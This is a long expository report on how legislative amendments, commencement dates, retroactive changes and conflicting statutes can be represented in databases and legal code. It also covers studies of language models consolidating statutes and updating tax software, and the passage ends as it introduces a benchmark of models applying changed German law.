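Many acts have no start date when they pass. In the UK, Parliament often leaves the date to a minister, who sets it later in a separate instrument called a commencement order. For example, section 18 of the Scotland Act 2016 provides for the UK's levy on rock, sand and gravel to stop applying in Scotland, but the regulations that appoint the day date from 2026. They appear in TSO's *Daily List 061*, a list of new official publications. For about ten years, a correct database would have held the section's text with no date for this change.

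Sometimes the order bringing an act into force is never made. The Easter Act 1928 would fix Easter Sunday as the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April, but no government has brought it into force. Software that fills an empty start date with the date of enactment would wrongly treat the Act as in force since 1928. The field has to stay empty, and a query has to be able to return "not in force, date unknown". EUR-Lex (2020), the EU's official legal database, announced a label of this kind for acts whose date of entry into force is not yet known.

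A start date can also depend on an event. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to a later Commission decision that standards and other support were ready, with fixed latest dates in case no decision came. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland preferred fixed extensions and considered them essential for legal certainty. The final regulation has fixed dates. Under the proposal, a database could have stored only the condition and the latest possible date, and someone would have had to watch for the decision.

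Backdated rules are the clearest reason for keeping record time. A database query for the rules that governed Germany's online pension overview on March 1, 2024 should return the old rules if the record date is June 2024, before the gazette published the relief act, and the backdated rules if the record date is November 2024. An official who followed the old rules in March made no mistake that anyone could have noticed then. A court that annuls a rule can similarly change which rules the database should return for a past date.

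It can be unclear whether a rule is backdated. The Omnibus inserted Article 4a into the AI Act, which in exceptional cases allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article as part of Chapter I, which under Article 113 applies from February 2, 2025. On a literal reading, the permission therefore applies from almost 18 months before the Omnibus entered into force. Under the preamble of the Omnibus, however, Article 4a applies from the date on which the AI Act itself began to apply, and the preamble elsewhere gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The difference matters to any company that processed such data in 2025. The database should store the entry into force, July 27, 2026, as certain and flag the date of application for a lawyer to review.

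A temporary rule usually comes with an end date, but that date can be extended automatically. The AI Act gives the Commission certain powers to amend or supplement the act for five years from August 1, 2024, then extends them for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends. Because the extension requires no new act, a database would be wrong if it closed the entry in 2029 just because the five years were over, or if it waited for an announcement before recording the extension.

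A suspended rule can stop applying while its text remains in force. When Germany suspended conscription in July 2011, it kept most of the Conscription Act in force but made those sections apply only in a state of tension or defence. The duties would have returned if the Bundestag had declared such a state. A version with one start date and one end date cannot represent a rule that stops and later resumes. The database needs several periods of application for the same wording, each linked to the decision that opened or closed it.

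### How far official records lag

All these designs depend on someone entering each change promptly. For legislation.gov.uk, the UK's official service and one of the better ones, the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* sets a target of at most three months after an amendment comes into force to add it to the text, though the editors are usually much faster. Until then, a notice above the provision is supposed to list the outstanding changes. But the editors typically take four to eight weeks to update the site's record of changes, and longer for very large acts. During that time, a page may report no known outstanding changes even though an amendment has already passed.

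Coverage is also uneven. Statutory instruments are the detailed rules that ministers make under acts. As of June 2026, the editors keep all acts up to date, but only those statutory instruments made since 2014 and a selection of older ones. They also update Northern Ireland's equivalents made since 2011. For most types of legislation, the revised text goes back only to February 1, 1991. An agent that needs a benefit rule as it stood in 1985, or the current wording of an obscure instrument from 1995, may have to work through the amendments itself.

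Consolidated texts are widely used in the EU, but EUR-Lex warns that they have no legal effect. Each one has a single start date. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, editors use the amending act's date of application if it has one, and otherwise the date it enters into force. If a decision takes effect when its addressee is notified, they use the date of publication instead. Some official dates are therefore editorial conventions, and an agent should not treat them as legal findings.

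When the EU corrects an error in an original act, the editors give the corrected text the act's original publication date. This makes sense for valid time, because the correction shows what the act should have contained from the start. But that date does not show when readers could first see the corrected wording, so anyone who wants to know what a company could have read before then also needs the correction's publication date.

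Prior and colleagues point out that Germany lacks an authoritative machine-readable record of past versions of its laws. In M's dispute, the gazette can prove the one-word change and its date, but the landlord's agent has to trust a private website or work backwards through the gazette to get the full wording of section 574b as it stood in December 2024.

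## Applying amendments to legal text and to the code built on it

Official databases lag because someone has to work each amendment into the existing text. Much of this work is mechanical. An amendment usually specifies a place in the text and the change to make there, such as replacing "schriftlich" with "in Textform" in the first sentence of section 574b(1). Software that can parse both parts can make the edit. If a program also encodes the provision, someone has to update the code too, which takes more judgment.

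### The amendment grammars of the US House

Under a rule from 1929, committees of the US House of Representatives must show how each bill they approve would change existing law. For large bills, committee experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes by hand. Without such a comparison, a bill can be nearly unreadable. Representative Tom Graves warned that a one-line "strike this" could remove 100 pages of law without members knowing what was in them (Roll Call, 2019).

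The House's Comparative Print Suite, which opened to staff in October 2022, produces these comparisons automatically. In *Executing United States Bills into Law*, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) describe how they built the suite's language processing. They collected 284,094 amending phrases from bills dated 2005 to 2018 and found the drafting so regular that 130 keywords covered 97.3% of the phrases.

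They then designed two small formal languages. CIMPL (Citation Modeling and Processing Language) identifies the part of the law that a bill amends, and AMPL (Amendment Processing Language) describes what to do there. The system handles only US federal law, but in its notation the change to section 574b would look roughly like this:

```
select law("Civil Code"):section("574b(1)");
strike search("schriftlich");
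insert "in Textform";
```

The first line is in CIMPL and narrows the search from the whole statute to one subsection. The other two lines are in AMPL. The software translates English into these commands using a dictionary that lists each keyword's possible grammatical roles. "Before" has three entries because it can mark where to insert text or identify one occurrence of a word, as in striking "and" before "the plan".

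AMPL also captures drafting conventions. A drafter who wants to remove a word throughout a section writes "each place it appears". Without that phrase, the word should occur only once, so the program raises a warning or an error if it finds a second occurrence. A separate renumbering command changes a clause's label but not its text. The program saves the result in a separate branch, a parallel copy of the law as this bill would change it.

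Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the system on 194,151 amendments in bills of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2022). It translated 94.5% of them into commands but carried out only 69.15%. In 12.35% of cases it could not find the cited law, mostly because the database was incomplete. US federal law has no single complete code, so bills amend several collections. In another 11.28%, the provision did not contain the text that the amendment referred to. Some of these failures are useful because they expose a drafter's typo or a conflict with another amendment. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz counted completed edits but did not check how many were correct.

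By July 2026, more than 400 House staff could use the tool that shows how a bill would change current law, and more than 70 Senate staff were trying it out (Office of the Clerk, 2026). A separate office, the Law Revision Counsel, incorporates enacted bills into the official US Code. In 2023, that office did not use the tool because its work also requires editorial judgment.

A language model can attempt the same edits without a hand-built grammar. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply 908 amendments to four German codes. Its text matched the published version exactly in 50.3% of cases. When it had to apply several amendments in a row, only 20.5% of the final texts matched, since after one wrong edit the text may no longer contain the words that the next amendment changes. Errors in reading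 the gazette's PDF files caused some of the mismatches. Such errors can greatly reduce accuracy. The paper cites a rule-based system for Japanese statutes that reached 99.47% accuracy on structured files, and a Greek one that started at 37.1% on inconsistent PDFs.

Automatic similarity scores averaged almost 98%, but most amendments change only a few words, so a text with the edit missing could score nearly as well. A legal expert examined 100 of the imperfect texts and found a material change to the provision in 36. Another 12 had errors in a more serious category, which includes writing "may" for "must" or "and" for "or". Most errors were easy to fix once someone noticed them. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but the study left out gazettes with retroactive amendments, which are among the hardest to get right.

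### Why Git does not fit legislation unaided

Git, the usual program for version control, records the date and author of each change along with an explanation. Legalese's *Manage rules in git and CI*, a tutorial for the L4 language, applies Git to law by treating the "diff", a line-by-line comparison of two versions, as the amendment, and undoing a change as a repeal.

The analogy fails for dates because Git records when someone saved a change, which is a form of record time, but has no field for valid time. If a maintainer had saved the new section 574b on the day the gazette published it, the current text would have been wrong for the two months before the section took effect. Undoing a change in Git also restores the earlier file, whereas repealing a rule does not necessarily revive the earlier rule, and the repealed rule normally still applies to old cases.

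An article that the Data Coalition republished from a newsletter adds that many recently amended US laws have no official current version to start from. Xcential, which the House hired to build its comparison software, co-wrote the article and has an interest in the argument. The article's point about diffs is still sound. If a bill inserts one paragraph and renumbers the next ten, an ordinary diff can mark all eleven as changed. A drafter needs a "legally-relevant diff" that separates the new paragraph from the new numbers, which the House system's renumbering command makes possible.

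Git is still a good way to track when each change was recorded, as long as the files themselves contain the effective dates. It cannot determine which of two amendments to the same words prevails, because that depends on legal rules of priority.

### Carrying a change into the code

In a simple example from the L4 tutorial, an amendment raises a qualifying age from 18 to 21 starting July 1, 2025. The programmer changes one number and updates two tests, which now check that the program accepts 21 and rejects 20 instead of accepting 18 and rejecting 17. Legalese recommends saving each amendment separately, with its tests and a note citing the amending act, so that a lawyer can compare the diff with the act.

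This edit deletes the old age limit, and the effective date appears only in the note, where the program can't read it. After the update, an 18-year-old who applied in June would fail the test. Legalese addresses this by labeling every released version, so that the team can rerun old cases on old rules. That works if each case falls entirely under one release, but it fails for the commercial leases in Germany's relief act, where two leases could fall under different wordings on the same day. It is safer to keep both rules in one program, each with its own conditions.

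For section 574b, the first task is to find everything that depends on the word "schriftlich". The test of the objection's form does, and so does the deadline rule, because a landlord who failed to explain the required form in good time may have to accept a late objection. The letter template that V's agent uses for notices therefore depends on the amended word too, but a programmer who searches only the rule program would miss it. If a notice in February 2025 still asks for a signed letter, it explains the form incorrectly, and V could lose the right to reject a late objection.

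Software can do some of this tracing for programs written in Catala. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French tax administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law. Catala's developers maintain catleg, a tool that compares the articles copied into a program with the text in Légifrance, the official French database. If the wording has changed, the programmer knows which code to review. The tool can't warn about a relevant article that nobody has copied into the program.

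*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a query that starts from an amending act and follows recorded links to every provision it changed, added or revoked. A text search would miss some of these provisions, because an amended provision often doesn't mention the act that amended it. An amendment's indirect effects on other provisions are harder to trace. *Tax Code Analysis Tool 1.0* (Price, Bueno and colleagues, 2026) links more than 1,900 sections of US tax law to the concepts and the people or organizations they cover, so that an analyst can look for other sections that a change might affect.

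The programmer then adds the new rule and keeps the old one for earlier dates, as in the pseudocode for M's case. The tests should cover both sides of the change:

| Form of objection | Date | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Email | December 31, 2024 | Invalid |
| Email | January 1, 2025 | Valid |
| Hand-signed letter | December 31, 2024 | Valid |
| Hand-signed letter | January 1, 2025 | Valid |
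| Phone call | January 1, 2025 | Invalid |

The email tests check the date of the change. The letter tests catch the mistake of reading "text form" as electronic messages only, and the phone call test confirms that some form is still required. A lawyer has to decide how to treat an email sent just before midnight on December 31 that arrives on January 1 before anyone can write that test. The tests also have to set a fixed date, because a test that uses the current date can pass in December and fail in January. The team can also run old cases through the program before and after the update. Any difference for an objection made before 2025 is a mistake, unless the team is deliberately correcting an earlier one.

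Large programs need far more tests than this. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a US tax program their sample returns exercised. For the 2024 tax year, a set with at most two samples per form reached 94.6% of the form cells but only 44.0% of the branches (the alternative paths that conditions create). A larger set of 51 returns reached 73.1% of the branches. Amendments often add branches, so an updated program can pass all its old tests without running the new rule.

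Often nobody knows the right result for a complicated case, but testers can still compare two related cases, a method called metamorphic testing. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) give the example of two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind. US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so the blind taxpayer must not owe more tax than the other. Using such tests, the team found that OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, gave wrong results in some unusual cases after its developers updated it from 2020 to 2021. A similar test for section 574b would check that adding a handwritten signature never makes an objection invalid.

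### Which amendments are hardest to encode

The number of words an amendment changes is a poor guide to how difficult it is to apply. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about Thai law, includes 759 questions that depend on amended sections. Giving the models the current text instead of the text in force at the time lowered their scores on the 428 questions where the amendment changed the deciding rule, but made no difference on the 331 where it changed only the wording. Amendments that change only the wording usually need no new code, but someone has to read them to confirm this.

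A changed amount is the easiest real change to apply, provided the program stores amounts by date. The main risk is using the wrong year. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes many annual amounts in the autumn before the year they apply to. In Bae's comparison, software that took the latest document issued before the filing date chose the wrong one for all 11 years tested. Applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the sample returns.

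A changed condition needs a new branch in the code and sometimes new facts. The tenant rule needs no new facts, since the program already had to know how the tenant objected. Some changes that look like new amounts also change conditions. For 2025, Congress raised the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000 for most taxpayers, but the cap shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000 until it is back at $10,000. Simply replacing $10,000 with $40,000 in the code would give many high earners too large a deduction.

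Redefining a term can affect many provisions at once. The German Civil Code defines "text form" in section 126b, and other provisions use the term. If the legislature changed that definition, the rule for M's objection would change even though section 574b stayed the same. In well-organized code, the definition is in one place, so the edit is small. The team's larger job is to review every rule that uses the term and keep the old meaning available for old cases.

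A restructured regime is usually the hardest change to apply, because there may be no old line to edit. Korea's 2015 reform of its company-size rules replaced limits on staff and capital with limits on revenue. A programmer had to write a new test for company size and encode how companies moved from the old system to the new one. Bae's program agreed with the companies' own statements in 83% to 86% of cases without the transitional provision, and in 89% to 90% with it. Transitional rules can make a simple amendment difficult too, as they did for the German commercial leases.

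### What a legal change costs in practice

The US tax and spending law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, forced states to reprogram the systems that decide who gets food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Among other changes, it requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. The systems therefore have to collect new information and apply many exemptions. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* puts the total for five states at $45.6 million or more, based on contractors' estimates.

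In Iowa, the estimated cost grew with the scope of the change. In March 2025, the contractor Accenture estimated that the state's own planned work requirement would cost up to $7 million to implement. By July, the estimate for the federal law's work requirement and other Medicaid provisions was about $20.3 million. Kentucky officials approved $1.6 million of initial changes as an emergency within days of the law's signing, because some of the food aid rules took effect almost immediately. Most of these figures are estimates, and the one for Illinois includes some unrelated work. Even so, they put the cost of implementing one major federal change at millions of dollars per state.

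The same law changed the income tax returns the IRS processed in early 2026. In December 2025, the IRS warned in an internal report that critical technology would not be ready for the start of the filing season, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office. IRS managers told the Treasury's inspector general that the programming for paper returns was not finished until mid-February, which added to the backlog, FedScoop reported. The new law may not have been the main cause, since the agency had also lost more than a quarter of its staff. Overall, the season went better than expected. The IRS processed nearly 139 million returns, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*.

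### Can language models update the code?

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues tested this task directly by giving two OpenAI models the 2021 changes to US tax brackets, deductions and a credit for low earners, with or without the program code for 2020. Each model wrote ten versions, and the team ranked them by how closely they resembled reference texts and how often their results agreed with one another.

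GPT-4's top-ranked versions were 48% to 100% accurate when it had the old code and 43% to 100% accurate when it did not. The older GPT-3.5 depended on the code much more, scoring 21% to 100% with it and at most 2% without it. As with the German statutes, similarity to the correct text was a poor test of whether an update was correct. One faulty update matched tax rates to the wrong brackets and risked counting the deduction for blindness twice, yet its similarity score was 0.972, compared with 0.977 for a correct version.

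Those models are now far out of date. Han and colleagues used current ones, but had them write a new program each year from the official tax forms and instructions. For the 2025 tax year, the first program by OpenAI's GPT-6 got 95% of the test returns completely right. After the model corrected its program using a separate set of returns, the score rose to 100%. Other models' programs did worse, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 85% or 95%, depending on how it received feedback on its errors. When GPT-6 calculated the returns itself without writing a program, it got at most 66% right, even with web search.

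In a closer check, Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of Opus's code with the reference code. Software proved 43 equivalent and found a conflicting result for each of the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of these cases and the reference in one, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 the instructions allow.

Writing the program from scratch avoids leaving parts of the old rule in the new code. It suits tax forms because the IRS has already worked each year's amendments into them, so the model never has to interpret an amending act. It is less suitable for section 574b, where one program needs both the old and the new rule. A new program may also omit interpretations that lawyers had settled in the previous one. To catch this, a team can run both programs on the same cases and check whether a specific amendment explains each difference. If none does, one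 of the programs is probably wrong.

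## Deciding which rule prevails when versions conflict

Updating a text or a program works only if it is clear which rule applies. Sometimes two valid acts conflict on the same question, and more careful editing cannot reconcile them.

### How conflicts arise

A legislature works on many bills at once, so two of them can amend the same section without either sponsor knowing about the other bill. Conflicts are especially likely in California because a bill that amends a section has to reprint it in full. Suppose a section sets a fee of $50 and a deadline of 30 days. Bill A changes the fee to $60, and Bill B changes the deadline to 45 days. If both pass, Bill A's text still has the old deadline and Bill B's text still has the old fee.

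In California, if two acts of the same session conflict, the one with the higher chapter number prevails unless it provides otherwise (Public.Law, *Government Code section 9605*). Acts are numbered in the order in which they reach the Secretary of State, and state law presumes that the governor approved them in that order, according to the California Secretary of State's *bill chapters* page. So if Bill B has the higher number, the fee goes back to $50.

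Capitol Weekly, which covers California politics, calls this "chaptering out". To prevent it, both bills need "double-jointing" language that lets both changes take effect, so the section ends up with a $60 fee and a 45-day deadline.

A program can apply this rule almost mechanically, but it has to check the year before comparing numbers, because sessions last two years and the numbering restarts each year. Every act from the second year counts as having a higher number than any act from the first. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, evidence that the governor approved the bills in a different order can overcome the presumption.

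Reprinting whole sections also makes it easy to record the wrong dates. Under the same law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, unaltered wording keeps its original date of enactment, and only new wording dates from the amendment. If a database dated the whole section from the latest bill, old wording would look new, and that error can decide a case in which the newer of two rules prevails.

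A section number in the US Code can refer to more than one provision. In April 1996, Congress added a section 1932 to title 28 that lets courts revoke a prisoner's credit toward early release for malicious lawsuits. In October it added another section 1932, on the fees of a judicial panel that coordinates related lawsuits. The two sections do not contradict each other, so both are law. But a database that used the section number as its only key might overwrite one with the other. It is safer to identify each provision by both its section number and the act that created it.

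An official code can also differ from the acts it compiles. From 1952, the US Code left out a 1916 provision that let national banks in small towns sell insurance, because the editors believed Congress had repealed it in 1918. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that the provision was still in force and that the confusion came from misplaced quotation marks in the 1916 act. When the Code and the original acts conflict, the acts prevail, except in titles of the Code that Congress has itself enacted as law.

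The hardest conflicts come from acts that don't mention each other. Section 568 of the German Civil Code requires notice ending a tenancy to be in writing. Suppose a future act, without mentioning section 568, lets landlords and tenants send each other all declarations by email. The wording of the two acts doesn't settle whether the new act repeals the old requirement by implication or the requirement survives as an exception to the new general rule.

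### Three maxims and where they disagree

Lawyers apply three maxims to such conflicts. A rule from a higher source, such as a constitution, prevails over one from a lower source (*lex superior*). A later rule prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*). The first maxim takes priority over the other two, which have no fixed order between them, as Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Normative Change*, a survey of logical models of changing law.

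In the email example, the later rule allows email, but the older, more specific rule requires paper. Courts often keep the specific rule in such cases, reasoning that the legislature would have mentioned it if it had wanted to abolish it. That is only a presumption about what the legislature intended, and the context can rebut it.

Maranhão and colleagues give a harder example about land beside roads. An older rule lets electricity distributors use this land as needed for their power lines. A new statute lets private companies that operate federal roads exploit it commercially, and one such company wants to charge a distributor for its power lines. The road company can rely on its rule being newer, while the distributor can argue that its own rule is more specific because it covers only one kind of user. But the road company can reply that its rule is more specific because it covers only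 privately operated roads.

The two rules conflict only if the distributor's right to "use" the margins means using them free of charge, and if "commercial" exploitation includes charging a distributor. Someone therefore has to interpret both rules before any maxim applies.

### Removing a consequence that nobody enacted

The maxims compare two rules, but a new rule can also contradict something that follows only from several old rules together. Here is another example from Maranhão and colleagues, with the rules relabeled:

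```
A   Brasília is the capital of Brazil.
B   The federal administration must be located in the capital.
C   The federal administration must be located in Rio de Janeiro.
```

The code contains rules A and B, and the legislature adds C. C is compatible with either rule alone, but it conflicts with the two together, which require the administration to be in Brasília. C is the later rule, so that requirement must be removed. Nobody enacted it as a separate rule, so the only way to remove it is to drop A or B.

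Dropping B leaves Brasília as the capital while the administration sits in Rio, so a budget rule that pays the capital for maintaining federal offices would send money to the wrong city. Dropping A leaves the law without a named capital, and naming any city except Rio would bring the contradiction back. Dropping both rules also resolves the contradiction, but it removes more than necessary.

The logicians Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied this problem in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*. They called the removal of a norm from a code derogation. According to a summary in the philosophy index PhilArchive, their solution was to impose a partial ordering on the regulations, a ranking that may leave some of them unranked against each other. If the choice is between dropping a norm in the constitution and dropping one in an ordinary statute, the ranking favors dropping the one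 in the statute. If neither norm outranks the other, both options remain open.

The same problem arises when new information contradicts what a person or a computer already believes. Peter Gärdenfors had been working on this problem, and in 1985 he, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson published a general theory of belief change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* recounts. The theory, called AGM after their initials, is still the core of research on belief revision.

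AGM has three operations. Expansion (+) adds a sentence, and contraction (−) removes one, along with enough of the rest that it no longer follows. Revision (\*) adds a sentence while keeping the whole set consistent. For a code K and a new rule C, it combines the other two:

```
K * C  =  (K − not-C) + C
```

The first step makes room for C by removing whatever contradicts it. It starts with the largest parts of the code that don't have the unwanted consequence, which for the Brazilian rules are {A} and {B}. A selection function then picks one or more of these parts and keeps only what they have in common. Picking {A} keeps A, picking {B} keeps B, and picking both keeps neither. Any of these choices removes the unwanted consequence, but the theory doesn't determine which one to make.

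Courts have resolved such conflicts in different ways. Maranhão and colleagues formalize a dispute over whether police who have only a search warrant may read the messages stored on a phone. The police also need an interception order if the messages count as communication, but not if they count as stored data, and therefore as property. Dropping any one of five rules would remove the contradiction. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated stored messages as communication in 2014 and as data in 2016. In a 2014 case about searches during arrests, the US Supreme Court instead kept the general power to search and made an exception for phones.

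### Priorities and two timelines

Defeasible logic instead leaves conflicting rules in the code. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. A priority relation records which rules are stronger, with r ≺ s meaning r is weaker than s. The logic also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but not establish its opposite.

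To prove a conclusion, the program first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion fails, either because one of its conditions does not hold or because a stronger rule defeats it.

The three maxims are ways to set priorities between rules. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the program draws neither conclusion. In the road case, it would conclude neither that the company may charge for the power lines nor that it may not. If a court then decided for the distributor, the maintainer could record the decision as a new priority. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) develops this method, in which only the priorities change and the rules stay the same.

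In the two-part paper *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo add time to this logic. They represent the law as a series of snapshots, one for each state of the legal system. Each snapshot has its own timeline of when each rule is in force. The series works roughly like record time in a database, and the timeline inside each snapshot corresponds to valid time.

Priorities depend on both timelines. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate this with the water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007, which banned watering gardens but let odd-numbered houses water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays:

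```
r   Watering is forbidden.
o   Odd-numbered houses may water.

In the 2007 snapshot:   Monday    o ≺ r
                        Tuesday   r ≺ o
```

The two rules stay the same all week, but their order changes from day to day and could differ again in a later snapshot.

This system treats amendments as meta-rules, which are rules whose conclusion is another rule, so two amendments can conflict and one can have priority. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues had already used defeasible logic for conflicts between dated amendments in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*. In these terms, California's chapter numbers determine which of two meta-rules is stronger.

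### What survives a repeal

The two timelines matter most when a rule ends, because its earlier effects survive an abrogation but not an annulment. A simplified version of tenant M's case shows the difference:

```
r1   The tenant objected by email
       ⇒  the objection has the required form
r2   The objection has the required form, and the tenant's hardship prevails
       ⇒  the tenancy continues
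r3   The landlord agreed to an extension
       ⇒  the tenancy continues
```

M objected by email on February 20, 2025, and M's hardship prevails. V has not agreed to an extension. In a snapshot from June 2027, rule r1 was in force on the day of the email and no rule supports the opposite conclusion, so the objection has the required form. Under rule r2, the tenancy therefore continues. Both conclusions hold until something ends them.

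Now suppose r1 falls on July 1, 2027. In one scenario the Bundestag repeals it from that day. In the other, the Constitutional Court declares it invalid from the start. Governatori and Rotolo would add one of these meta-rules to the July snapshot:

```
Abrogation:   r1 is void (⊥)  from July 1, 2027
Annulment:    r1 is empty (∅) from January 1, 2025
```

A void rule still exists but no longer produces any conclusion, whereas an empty rule means no rule exists for the dates concerned. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021) explain the distinction in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*.

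In the July snapshot, r1 still has its full content on February 20, 2025, because the abrogation makes the rule void only from July 2027. M's email therefore still has the required form, and the tenancy continues. If another tenant emails an objection in August 2027, r1 produces no conclusion, so the program cannot establish that the objection has the required form.

After the annulment, the derivation takes more steps:

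1. Rule r1 is now empty on the date of M's email, so nothing in the July snapshot supports the form of the objection.
2. The older snapshots still contain the conclusion that the tenancy continues. Nobody annulled r2, which produced it, so the conclusion could carry over into the new snapshot.
3. To prevent this, Governatori and Rotolo mark the form of the objection as annulled. They add a copy of r2 that passes the mark on to the continued tenancy.
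4. A defeater blocks each marked conclusion. The program can no longer establish that the tenancy continues.

If V had agreed to an extension, r3 would support the continued tenancy independently. Governatori and Rotolo add a stronger rule for such cases, which keeps the mark off any conclusion that has another valid basis. The results are:

| Conclusion | June 2027 snapshot | After abrogation | After annulment |
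|---|---|---|---|
| M's email of February 2025 has the required form | Established | Established | Not established |
| M's tenancy continues | Established | Established | Not established |
| M's tenancy continues, if V agreed to an extension | Established | Established | Established |
| An email of August 2027 has the required form | Established | Not established | Not established |

The annulment does not alter the June snapshot, so an auditor can still see that an agent that accepted M's email in 2025 followed the law as it stood at the time.

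Tamargo and colleagues show how much can depend on whether a law is abrogated or annulled, using an Italian act of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and other top officials while they were in office. Suspending proceedings also pauses the time limit for prosecution. In their hypothetical case, a prime minister took bribes at the beginning of 2006. If the legislature abrogates the act at the beginning of 2011, two and a half years have counted toward the time limit. If the Constitutional Court annuls it at that point instead, about five years have counted, because the time limit is treated as never having been paused.

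Actual repeals don't always fit either pattern, because one effect of the old rule may survive while another does not. In an example from the first part of Governatori and Rotolo's paper, a 2006 rule classes people with incomes below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people free housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the limit to €3,000 and grants medical aid to the needy. A lawyer could argue that someone with an income of €4,000 should keep the housing but should not use the old "needy" status to claim the new medical aid.

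An annulment can also leave some of a statute's effects in place. When Germany's Constitutional Court voids a statute, already final civil judgments based on it generally stand, but nobody may enforce them. If M had won a final judgment before July 2027, the simple annulment above would give the wrong result. A lawyer has to specify which effects survive before the program can work out the rest.

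### Objections to belief revision as a model

Governatori and Rotolo developed the two timelines because they thought belief revision could not represent these differences. Their first objection is that AGM works on everything that follows from a code without recording which rule produced which effect. Suppose the law taxes people with high incomes at the top rate, and Nino has a high income. It follows that the top rate applies. If someone removes Nino's high income from this set of conclusions, the statement that the top rate applies remains with no condition attached, so a correction to the facts about one taxpayer has created a rule that taxes everyone at the top rate.

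One reply is to revise the listed rules instead of their consequences, an approach called base revision. Governatori and Rotolo found that deleting a rule from the list works for annulment, but for abrogation it also deletes past effects that should survive. Rotolo later softened this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), arguing that under some restrictions base revision can capture significant aspects of both annulment and abrogation.

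Maranhão and colleagues give another reason to pay attention to the list: two codes with identical consequences can change differently under the same amendment. For example, one code might accept objections in text form and define email as text form. A second code might have the same two rules and also expressly allow objections by email. Both codes allow M's email today. If the legislature removes email from the definition, the first code no longer allows it, while the second arguably still does.

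A more technical dispute concerns recovery, AGM's requirement that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores everything that was there before. Many researchers reject it, and for some logics of rules it is incompatible with AGM's other basic requirements for contraction. Little is lost by dropping it, since AGM's method of revision works without it.

The objection about time is more serious. Tamargo and colleagues respond by attaching an interval to each statement and letting a revision shorten it. If a rule is effective from 2001 to 2008 and a contradictory one takes effect in 2006, the old rule remains effective from 2001 to 2005. This handles ordinary repeals well and is much simpler than the defeasible system. But the intervals record only when rules and their effects hold. The method has no equivalent of the series of snapshots, so after a retroactive change there is no record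 of the earlier state.

Critics also complain that AGM often allows several results. Maranhão and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is part of the law itself, and that a good model should show lawyers the available choices. This is persuasive for the Brazilian capital, where the legislature left two solutions open. But the model still needs criteria for choosing between them, and they accept that finding such criteria is a main challenge for their approach. They also sensibly suggest using AGM to describe which rules belong to the code and defeasible logic to describe what effects those rules have. An agent handling M's case mostly needs defeasible logic, while someone drafting a repeal would benefit from AGM.

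### Which conflicts need a court or a legislature

Logic can settle a conflict if the law contains a criterion that a program can check, such as the rank of two sources or California's chapter numbers. It can also trace the effects of a repeal once someone has specified the repeal's type, its dates and any effects that survive. Even without a criterion, software can find contradictions between encoded rules and list the smallest changes that would remove them.

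A court has to decide whether two provisions conflict, which is more specific, and whether a later act has repealed an earlier one by implication. Until it does, both should stay in the database. De Martim recommends that a search for either one also show any recorded conflict that nobody has authoritatively resolved. The legislature has to fill other gaps. For example, a court can rule that the provision naming Brasília as the capital is no longer valid, but choosing a new capital is a political decision.

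An agent may have to act before anyone has decided which rule prevails. Often it can do something that is lawful under either one. For example, if the imagined email act passed without mentioning section 568, V's agent could still give notice in a hand-signed letter, which would be valid either way.

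## How well language models apply law that has changed

Most amendments leave no conflict between valid rules, so an agent only has to find the version that governs the facts and apply it. Researchers have begun to measure how reliably language models do this, using German, Chinese, Korean, Thai and US law.

The experiments look for staleness (old rules applied to new facts) and recency bias (new rules applied to old facts).

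### Old rules applied to new facts

M's case is one of 312 questions that Prior and colleagues put to commercial models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 697 questions with answers, based on successive versions of provisions in six German statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312. They rejected questions if the amendment was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, the case mixed several issues, or the answer contained a legal error.

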